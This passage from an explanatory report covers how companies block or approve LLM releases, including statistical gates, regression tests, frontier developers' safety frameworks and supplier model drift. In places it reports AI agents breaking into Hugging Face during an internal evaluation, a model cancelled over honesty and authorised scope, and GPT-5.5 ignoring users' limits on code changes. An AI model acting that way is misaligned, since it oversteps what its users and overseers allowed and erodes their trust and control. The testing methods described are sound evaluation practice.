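Maiorano did check the gate's verdicts on individual answers against other opinions. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 60 test cases without seeing the results, 40 of which the gate had passed and 20 of which it had failed. The two verdicts matched in 38 cases, or 63.3%. Some of those matches would happen by luck, so Maiorano used Cohen's kappa, which discounts them:

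κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judging model passed 44 answers and failed 16. At random, verdicts in those proportions would match 57.8% of the time, which gives

κ = (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) = 0.13

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.13 is very low. Much of the disagreement is harmless, because 16 of the gate's 20 failures were for slow replies, which a judge given only the text can't detect.

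More worrying, the judging model failed 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off. If the judge was right and those 40 were typical of all the answers the gate passed, the assistant's real success rate was about 76%, which is below the gate's own floor, and not the 98% that the gate recorded on average. This estimate is rough because the 40 were not a simple random sample. But two human reviewers also agreed poorly with the gate, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00.

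The thresholds also have problems, because Maiorano based most of them on the same system's scores in earlier trials. For example, builds normally completed 92–95% of tasks, so a floor of 80% left room for variation. A floor chosen this way can detect a breakdown, but it doesn't show whether normal performance is good enough. Scores can also slide well below normal before they cross it.

The 95% safety floor lets a build fail one safety test in 20. Many of these tests are deliberate attacks, so this doesn't mean that one customer in 20 would come to harm. But the floor treats all safety failures alike. If the shop had 100 safety tests, five of them about customers' addresses, the assistant could fail all five and still meet the floor. Maiorano suggests at least 99% for medical uses, but a separate floor for each serious harm would be better than a higher overall floor. The threshold for outright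 rejection is only 66.5%, so a build that failed three safety tests in ten would just be put on hold.

The decision procedure printed with the paper also has a mistake, because it treats a higher number as better for every measure, including reply time. It would count a build with a reply time below 10.5 seconds as a severe failure and put one between 10.5 and 15 seconds on hold. None of the 38 builds would have passed. The reported decisions follow the correct logic, so the company's own program was presumably different, but anyone who copies the printed one will reject builds for replying quickly.

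One advantage of the design is its speed. A typical run took about seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds, so testing time would not explain a missed deadline.

### Testing the tests with planted faults

If a gate has rejected only two builds, it is unclear whether it would catch other faults. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) planted faults in a system that used GPT-4.1 to send support tickets to the right department. One altered prompt skewed the choice of department. Another removed important safety instructions, including a ban on asking customers for passwords. Maiorano tried both on two collections of tickets, with 60 tickets in each test, and compared the results with those of the unaltered prompt.

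The gate rejected all four combinations. Removing the safety instructions cut the share of replies that obeyed policy from over 93% to zero, which any test should catch. On general customer-support tickets, the skewed prompt would have looked like an improvement to a team that measured only accuracy. It sent seven percentage points more tickets to the right department and properly completed three points more, but policy compliance fell by eight points.

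The harness also combines its measures into a single readiness score, a weighted average:

R = Σ(weight × measure) / Σ(weights)

In the version for teams that care most about speed, policy compliance has a weight of 0.15 and speed has a weight of 0.30, so a four-point gain in speed offsets an eight-point drop in compliance. Maiorano avoids this by making compliance a separate hard condition, so a candidate that breaks policy fails regardless of its total score.

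But all four planted changes were bad, so a gate that rejected everything would have done equally well. The smallest drop in compliance that led to a rejection was two points, or about one ticket in 60, which could easily happen by chance. A fair trial also needs harmless changes. Before trusting its refund test, the shop could check that deleting the refund rule from the prompt fails the test and that rewording the greeting passes it.

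The paper's figures also include a regression that nobody planted. Maiorano revised the ordinary prompt, and the new version was faster on both collections and more accurate on one. But it lowered policy compliance by about eight points on both, as much as the skewed prompt that the gate had rejected. Most regressions happen this way, as part of a change that looks like a sensible improvement.

### What stops a release at the largest developers

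The safety policies of the largest developers cover rarer and much greater harms than the shop's list, and they work differently. A high score on a test of a dangerous ability delays the release until the developer has added safeguards and someone has judged them good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and the more dangerous Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this meant that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

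OpenAI therefore blocks a release when it judges the safeguards insufficient. It defines the levels mostly in words, and its leadership makes the final decision. This is reasonable for abilities that nobody has measured before, but it leaves room for optimism that a fixed score would prevent.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over honesty and staying within its authorised scope, neither of which is one of the three tracked abilities. The grounds for OpenAI's best-known block were therefore not in the document that outsiders would check.

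Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly requires a governance body to accept a written argument that the safeguards are adequate before a model that has reached a "critical capability level" becomes generally available. These levels are also defined by descriptions, without scores.

The lists of harms differ, though. OpenAI downgraded manipulation and disinformation, as Fortune reported, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Presumably at least one company is wrong about whether manipulation should block a release.

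xAI published numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allowed release if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. This test puts a model under pressure to contradict what it answers when nobody is pressing it.

The limit on restricted requests matches Maiorano's 5%. The honesty limit is very loose. By xAI's own model cards, Grok 4 was dishonest in 43% of cases and Grok 4.1, with reasoning switched on, in 49%, and both were within the limit. The rule allowed this increase because it set an absolute limit but none relative to the previous release. Still, outsiders could see that the rule allowed the increase only because xAI had committed to a number. The other developers state their conditions in words, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

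### When developers can relax their own rules

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise concerned development more than release, but the company will face the same competitors when it decides whether to block a release.

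According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

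Such clauses have some justification, because withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people if it is already on sale elsewhere. But every developer can reason that way. Once one careless company has released a dangerous model, each further release adds only a little risk, so the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the company that wants to release the model also estimates the risk.

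In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies would not lose business by waiting, RBC-Ukraine reported. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. This is still a proposal, but it addresses the competitive problem better than a clause that lets each company loosen its own rules.

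The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI still used the existing framework to assess Astra on 1 September, and its *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts between 7 October and 9 November.

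One reason OpenAI decided to rewrite its safety rules is that a block on release can come too late. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any customer had the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore promised stronger safeguards at every stage of training. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. If a model can do harm while its developer is testing it, some blocking criteria have to apply before testing starts.

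### What the law requires before release

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal release blocker. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, although in some cases the full report may come up to 15 working days late. The code prescribes no scores, and each developer chooses its own levels and decides whether it has met them.

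California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report no later than the day they release a new frontier model, and it must include a summary of their risk assessments. The act doesn't set a test that the model must pass, but the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that writes a blocking rule into its framework therefore takes on a legal duty to follow it, which unfortunately also gives it a reason to keep the rule vague.

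OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California act and the EU code. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and as including internal practices that go beyond the law. Whether a regulator could enforce one of OpenAI's promises may therefore depend on which document contains it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced much of this with duties similar to California's.

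None of these rules is aimed at a furniture shop with a chatbot, but the shop is still liable under ordinary consumer and data-protection law for what the chatbot does.

### Blocking on a concern without a score

Testers sometimes notice a fault before anyone has a test for it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let testers' judgement stop a launch. Such a promise needs a procedure, because without one a manager with good test results will overrule a tester who has only a vague worry.

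At the shop, any service agent who tries out a candidate could place a hold on it for two working days. The agent would have to name the possible harm and attach the conversations that caused the worry. A colleague who did not build the candidate would then try to reproduce the problem in, say, 50 new conversations. If the problem appears, the shop can start building a test for it and set a threshold for later releases. If it doesn't, the hold ends unless the agent persuades the person who signs waivers to extend it. Without the time limit, one nervous tester could block releases indefinitely, and managers would soon stop inviting testers who are likely to raise concerns.

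Testers can often turn a vague impression, such as that a model is "a bit pushy", into something they can count. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it redo parts of real coding sessions, used a monitoring model to flag bad behaviour, and had staff group the flagged sessions by what had gone wrong. The problems that had become more common included ignoring users' limits on code changes, acting when the user had only asked a question, and treating existing work as the model's own. OpenAI judged nearly all of this to be of low severity and released the model knowing which problems had increased.

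The shop should also record how often these holds turn out to be right. After 20 holds, it will know whether to pause for two days or ten minutes when an agent is uneasy.

### Variants that escape the list

Even a complete list of blocking tests fails if customers use a different version of the model from the one tested. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered the first. Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued in a post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research, and said they could find no published safety evaluation of it.

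A commenter pointed out that Pro appeared to use the same weights as Thinking, with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and selects the best, so it was probably not a separate model. OpenAI had explained that it did not rerun most tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, which also made several attempts in parallel, because it regarded the ordinary version's results as strong proxies. Mahajan and the co-author corrected the post, apologised for missing this and kept their recommendations.

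OpenAI's argument has some merit. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask it the same question many times and pick the best answer, so tests of that model should already account for determined users. The authors themselves thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

But the same weights can produce quite different results depending on the software that runs them. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If the software makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a success, it will complete the task 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). With a blocking threshold of 50%, the ordinary version would pass, but a Pro version that makes eight attempts would not. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made the general point about an earlier Pro release when he wrote that the term "system card" implies that "the model isn't the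 only thing that matters".

OpenAI's practice partly supports him. It ran its biological tests on GPT-5's Pro version because the ordinary version was already near the High threshold and the extra attempts might have made a difference. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4. Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 card that it generally used the ordinary model's results for Pro, but had tested Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. This rule is sensible if the developer decides which cases those are before it has a launch date.

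For the shop, the rule means listing every way the assistant will run. Perhaps trade customers get a version that reasons for longer and can refund up to £500. The shop needn't repeat its tone test for this version, but it should repeat every test involving money, because a version with ten times the refund limit can lose ten times as much on each mistake.

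## Checking that the new version has not broken what worked

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to replace the model behind its customer assistant. It tests both versions on 2,000 stored questions about deliveries, returns and medication. The current version passes 1,700 and the new version passes 1,730, so the score rises from 85% to 86.5%. Based on those totals, the pharmacy would release the new version.

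The totals don't show which questions each version got right, though. The pharmacy can find out by comparing the results question by question:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 1,640 | 60 |
| Incumbent fails | 90 | 210 |

The candidate correctly answers 90 questions that the previous version got wrong, but gets 60 wrong that the previous version got right. The score reflects only the net gain of 30, so it would be the same if the candidate had gained 30 answers and lost none, or gained 230 and lost 200. The 60 lost answers are called negative flips. Twenty of them are among the 100 questions about medication, where the candidate gains only 4. Its score on those questions falls from 92 to 76, and better answers on other topics, such as parcels, don't make up for errors that could give a customer the wrong dose.

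### How often updates break things

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, which is 3% for the pharmacy. They trained the same photo-labelling network twice, changing only its random starting point. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly but differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images without changing the overall score. This happens because training can produce many networks that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

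Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that grows as the new model's outputs move away from the old model's. The penalty is heavier on images the old model labelled correctly. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared old and new versions of several small open models, after training each version for particular tasks. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the cases were negative flips, which the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Since overall accuracy rose slightly, slightly more cases must have gone from wrong to right.

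They found more flips where the gain in accuracy was small. This is partly because a very weak old model has few correct answers to lose. Even so, a flat score does not show that an update is harmless. A minor version number is not much of a guide either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, found that minor updates can be more stable than major ones, but that the amount of breakage depended heavily on the prompt.

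Echterhoff and colleagues also trained an add-on for the new model. Training kept it close to the new model where the add-on's predictions were right and pulled it towards the old model where they were wrong. Flips in the Llama case fell by about 40%, but accuracy also rose by more than six points, so some of the improvement probably came from the model making fewer mistakes overall. The add-on slightly increased flips for one of the other updates. A company that rents its model usually can't train such an add-on, because doing so requires the model's weights.

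Another idea is to keep the old model running and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign that would identify those questions, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' predictions. No single sign worked across all the tasks and updates. In three examples they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, and only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, going back lost about as many correct answers as it recovered, or more. These were small open models, but for now a company can't count on catching individual regressions after launch.

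Published flip rates need careful reading because researchers use different denominators. The pharmacy's 60 flips are 3% of all its questions. Sheng and Lu would divide by the 1,700 that the incumbent got right, which gives 3.5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes measuring the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which here is 60 out of 270, or 22%. The choice can matter a great deal. In one of the maths tests in *MUSCLE*, 11.6% of the cases flipped, but the old version had solved only 26.7% of them, so the update broke more than two-fifths of the cases that used to work.

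### Separating real losses from noise

Some of the pharmacy's 60 flips come from chance rather than faults in the candidate. When the pharmacy runs the incumbent twice on the same 2,000 questions, about 25 answers go from right to wrong and about 25 from wrong to right, because the model's answers vary between runs. If the candidate varies as much as the incumbent, chance accounts for perhaps 25 of the 60 flips, and the other 35 or so are real regressions.

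A rule that allows no flips would therefore block every release. Even the current version would fail it, because its results change when the tests are rerun an hour later.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against removing the variation by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, unless the company wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time at its normal temperature. At zero it will always pick the likelier answer, so it will be right every time. If an update lowers the 60% to 45%, the assistant will be wrong every time in the test, which exaggerates the decline. The test would also miss a drop from 95% to 55% on another question, because the correct answer is still the likelier one, although customers will now get a wrong answer almost half the time.

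Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured how much this matters. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, and ran each question ten times on each model. He then borrowed a method that psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved:

reliable change index = change in the question's pass rate / standard error of that change

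A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change. The average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but 10.3% of the questions became reliably worse for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature zero. A quarter of the changes flagged by the single runs were not reliable, and the single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes.

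The comparison is useful, but its counts of worsened questions are less certain. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, Qwen's count was within the range that chance could produce. That check gives Llama's count as 270, which is above the shuffling limit of 229, but 10.3% of 2,000 is 206, which is below it. Regression to the mean also contributes to the counts, as Cacioli acknowledges, because a question that the old model always got right can only stay the same or get worse.

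That last effect can mislead a company that builds its test from questions the incumbent answered well. If the pharmacy stores 500 questions because the assistant answered them well last month, noise can only produce losses, and every candidate will look like a regression. The pharmacy should choose questions regardless of how the incumbent did on them, and rerun both versions for each comparison.

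The same problem arises when staff investigate the 60 flips. It makes sense to run each of those questions ten more times on both versions, but staff should count only the new runs. They picked these questions because the candidate had failed them, so including the first result would make the candidate look worse than it is.

Repeated runs help with the whole test too. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from hopeless to trivial, asking each one *K* times multiplies the variance of the average score by

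(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the model's answers typically add more variation than the choice of questions does, so a few repeats are usually worth running.

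### Testing the medication group

The pharmacy still has to decide whether 20 flips against 4 gains could be due to chance. McNemar's test is designed for paired results like these, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, describes its exact form. The test ignores questions that both versions passed or both failed, because they can't show which version is better. In the medication group, that removes 76 questions and leaves 24.

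If the two versions were equally good, each of the 24 would be as likely to be a gain as a flip, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 4 or fewer gains in 24 tosses is

(1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.00077

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Two equally good versions would produce a result at least this uneven only about once in 650 comparisons.

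Random variation adds about equally to the flips and the gains, provided nobody picked the questions by their results. It therefore makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't tend to create a false one.

The p-value shows only that the loss is probably real. To decide whether the loss is big enough to block the release, the pharmacy compares it with the margin of two percentage points that it set before the test. The measured fall is 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 25. Even the low end of that range is well over the margin, so the medication group blocks the release.

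The overall improvement is probably real as well, since the same test on all 2,000 questions, with 90 gains and 60 flips, gives a p-value of about 0.018. But the candidate is worse at medication, so a company that looked only at the average would release something dangerous.

Pairing the two versions' answers question by question gives the pharmacy a margin of error of 1.2 points. If it had compared 85% with 86.5% as though the versions had answered different questions, the margin would have been about 2.2 points, and the 1.5-point gain would have been too small to rule out luck. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra questions.

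### When a test is too small to clear a candidate

A test that finds no significant fall may still have missed a real one. Suppose another group of 100 questions, on allergies, has 5 flips and 5 gains. The measured change is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 points worse to 6 points better. With a margin of two points, the pharmacy can't tell whether the candidate is acceptable. OpenAI's finding that most of GPT-5.5's regressions were statistically insignificant has the same weakness, unless the tests were large enough to detect a fall that mattered.

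The pharmacy can decide based on where the interval falls. If all of it is worse than the margin, the pharmacy blocks the release. If all of it is better, the group passes. If it straddles the margin, the pharmacy holds the release and tests more questions. The allergy group would need about 960 questions to narrow the interval to two points either way. In Miller's own example, a test needs a similar number, about 970, to detect a three-point difference four times in five. He suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

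Few companies have 1,000 good questions about allergies. Asking each question several times can partly make up for this. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, which is still much more than two points. A company with a small test for a serious harm may be able to detect only large regressions, and may have to rely more on safeguards outside the model.

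All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the pharmacy produced its 100 medication questions by writing 20 questions in five wordings each. The 20 flips might then come from four questions that failed in every wording, and the four gains might all come from one other question. Four flips against one gain gives a p-value of 0.375, which is too high to indicate a regression. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions rather than individual rewordings.

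The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time actually gives them between 24% and 43% of the time. A company can best check its whole procedure by running it on two sets of answers from the incumbent model. If the procedure reports a difference in more than about one in 20 such runs, something is wrong with it, because there is no difference to find.

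### Forty tests and a harmless release

Suppose the pharmacy divides its questions into 40 groups and blocks a release if any of them gets significantly worse. Each test wrongly fails a harmless candidate 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The pharmacy would block 87% of its harmless releases.

Naming a few groups in advance helps a great deal. The pharmacy might choose five, including medication and allergies, where a mistake could injure someone. It can then apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate, here 5%, by the number of tests. A fall in any of the five groups counts only if its p-value is below 0.01, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The medication result, at 0.0015, is well below that threshold.

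If nobody had named medication in advance, and an analyst had searched all 40 groups for the worst one, the threshold would be 0.00125, and the same 20 flips and 4 gains would narrowly miss it. The threshold is lower because anyone who searches 40 groups is fairly likely to find one that looks bad by luck. The pharmacy could also have used a one-sided test, which checks only for falls. That gives a p-value of 0.0008, which is below the threshold. There is a reasonable argument for a one-sided test in a release decision, but the pharmacy has to choose it before seeing the results.

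Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real regressions harder to detect. If no items in a group went from fail to pass, six going from pass to fail are enough to reach a significance threshold of 0.05, but reaching 0.00125 takes eleven. For dosing errors, five extra failures are a lot to overlook for the sake of fewer false alarms.

Where the harm is serious, it is probably better to keep the 5% threshold, retest any failed group with fresh questions, and block the release only if the group fails again. A group with no real fault fails twice one time in 400, so the chance of a false alarm across 40 groups is about 10%. The second test should be larger than the first, because if each test catches a real fault 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time.

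Comparing several candidates at once also increases the number of tests, so the candidate with the best score may simply have been lucky. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models, which make 36 possible pairs. After correcting for that many comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) likewise recommends both pairing results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

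### Cases that must always pass

Some failures are too serious to allow any margin. If a customer writes that their throat is swelling after taking a tablet, the pharmacy's assistant must tell them to call an ambulance, and doing so 97% of the time is not enough. The pharmacy should keep a short list of such cases and block the release if the candidate fails any of them.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of high-value test cases that includes earlier failures. The set runs automatically whenever the supplier, the model version, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The tests check for broken constraints rather than identical wording, so the assistant can say either "ring 999" or "call an ambulance now".

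The list has to be short because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the list has 20 cases and the pharmacy runs each ten times, a version that fails one attempt in 1,000 has an 18% chance of failing at least once. The list should therefore include only cases that the incumbent gets right almost without exception. If the incumbent sometimes fails a case that matters this much, the pharmacy needs a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter that recognises emergencies and shows a fixed message.

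A clean result has limits too. Passing all 200 attempts shows only that the failure rate on those cases is probably below 1.5%.

### When the supplier changes the model

Everything so far assumes that the pharmacy knows when its model changes, but a company that rents a model may not. The best-known study of this problem is also a good lesson in how to score a model.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked for solutions to 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

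The June version of GPT-4 had started putting quotation marks around its code, which make a chat window display it neatly but stopped the code from running. Many people took the result as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. A critic rescored the answers without the quotation marks and found that 35 of the 50 June answers were correct, against 26 in March, according to *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Chen and colleagues include the same comparison in their revised paper, with a rise from 52% to 70%.

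The June version of the model was better at programming but worse at following the instruction to produce only code. It was an improvement for a person reading the answer, but nine in ten requests would now fail in a product that fed the answer straight into another program. A company should therefore score correctness and format separately, and run the format test through the same software that its product uses.

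The maths test in the study's first version had a different flaw, because all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On their account, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed.

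Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because they had left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites, many of which are even or end in five. The March version could spot some of these easy cases. So the later version was probably worse, but by much less than the first figures suggested.

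The furniture shop could make the same mistake with its refund test. If every claim in the test is invalid, an assistant that refuses every refund will get full marks, so the test needs valid claims as well.

Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. They also ran each version twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7% of the June version's, which is good evidence that most of the change between versions was not noise. More companies should run each version twice when they compare a new model with an old one.

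Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model can keep an ability while changing how it behaves, and that a change in behaviour is enough to break a product. The study supports this with improvements as well as declines. A tool for answering questions from Wikipedia worked with GPT-4 only 1.2% of the time in March, partly because the model ignored the format the tool expected, and 37.8% of the time in June.

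### What a customer company can do about it

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies manage a rented model like any other supply they depend on. A company would write down what its product needs, group its tests by risk, and block an update if the results for any group fall below its threshold. For a programming assistant, the paper suggests that database code might have to pass more than 95% of its tests, while structured data has to be in the right format every time.

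Researchers tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts covering login functions, data checks and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's website and did much of the checking by hand. Database and login code held up well, but structured output changed a lot between models. One model wrapped its answers in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. An overall score could easily have hidden these differences, so the trial supports testing each kind of risk separately.

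It supports little beyond that. The paper lists failures without giving pass rates, and some of its comparisons are between small and large models, which differ for reasons unrelated to updates. With three runs, a fault that appears in one answer out of ten would go unnoticed 73% of the time. Chishti and colleagues say that they set the thresholds by intuition, that their prompts do not guarantee coverage, and that the same prompt sometimes passed on one run and failed on the next.

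This last limit affects their most striking result. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day, which they think suggests an unannounced change by the supplier. That is possible, since Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 altered answers without any change of model name. But chance could also explain the result. If the function fails one time in five and they ran it three times each day, it would pass every run on the first day and fail at least once on the second about a quarter of the time, even if the supplier changed nothing.

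The GPT-4 study by Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, and customers could ask for either, although it has also been cited as a case of drift without a version change. Choosing a fixed version is known as pinning, and it is the first measure a company should use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning wherever the supplier allows it, rerunning the tests after even a minor update, and keeping a few "canary" questions whose answers reveal a change in the model's character.

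The serving software can still change after the model is pinned, so the pharmacy should also run a small set of questions every night. Because the test runs every night, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, while a 0.1% rate would produce about one every three years. The pharmacy can wake an engineer only when a result crosses the stricter threshold, and rerun the test in the morning after a milder result.

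Suppliers also retire old versions. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. The pharmacy can't block an update by keeping the old version once the supplier has retired it, so it should start comparing the two as soon as the new one is available, while it can still run both on the same day. If the medication group fails, the pharmacy has time to change the prompt, try another supplier, or have the assistant pass questions about doses to a pharmacist.

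## Judging a failed safety evaluation

Suppose the furniture shop runs 300 test conversations in which a stranger tries to get a customer's address, and the new assistant gives it out in one of them. This is a blocking test, so the release stops. Staff should then reproduce the failure, check the test, measure how often the fault occurs and how much harm it could do, choose a response, and test the changed version from the beginning. People in a hurry tend to skip to the response, usually a new line in the prompt, and then can't tell whether the line worked because they never measured how common the fault was.

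### Reproducing the failure

Before anyone changes anything, the shop saves the conversation, the model version, the prompt, the settings and everything the tools returned. It then runs the same conversation 50 more times on both the candidate and the current assistant. If the candidate leaks the address six times and the current assistant never does, the fault is probably new. If both leak it, customers are already at risk, and the shop should remove the current assistant's access to addresses that day.

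Even if neither version leaks it again, the shop can't dismiss the failure. The saved conversation proves that the leak happened once, and a fault that occurs in 5% of attempts has an 8% chance of not appearing in 50 attempts. Staff can look for the fault in similar conversations, such as one with a stranger who claims to be the courier.

The reruns need the same settings as the original test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card (safety report) for a ChatGPT update, OpenAI ran its content and mental-health tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its tests of dangerous abilities at the highest setting. A fault in quick answers may disappear when the model reasons for longer, so an engineer who reruns a failed test at a higher setting could wrongly dismiss the failure as a fluke.

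### Checking the test

The test itself may be wrong. Many companies have a second model grade the conversations, and that model might mistake the shop's own address for the customer's. Or, because of an error in the test data, the "stranger" might be the person who placed the order.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, included scores on HealthBench, the company's test of health advice. On 22 September OpenAI replaced Astra's scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation, though it gave no details of the mistake in its change log. On the corrected figures, Astra scored 36.6 on the hardest version of the test, against 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and matched or beat Sol on the other three versions. The correction gave no reason to withdraw the model, but the model had already been out for 19 days.

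HealthBench also shows how easily a small slip can change a result. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking scheme, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cost 1.47 points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

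The same adjustment lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 64.1 to 60.5. Comparing Astra's adjusted score with Sol's unadjusted one would show a gain of 0.6 points instead of 4.2. OpenAI's mistake may have been quite different.

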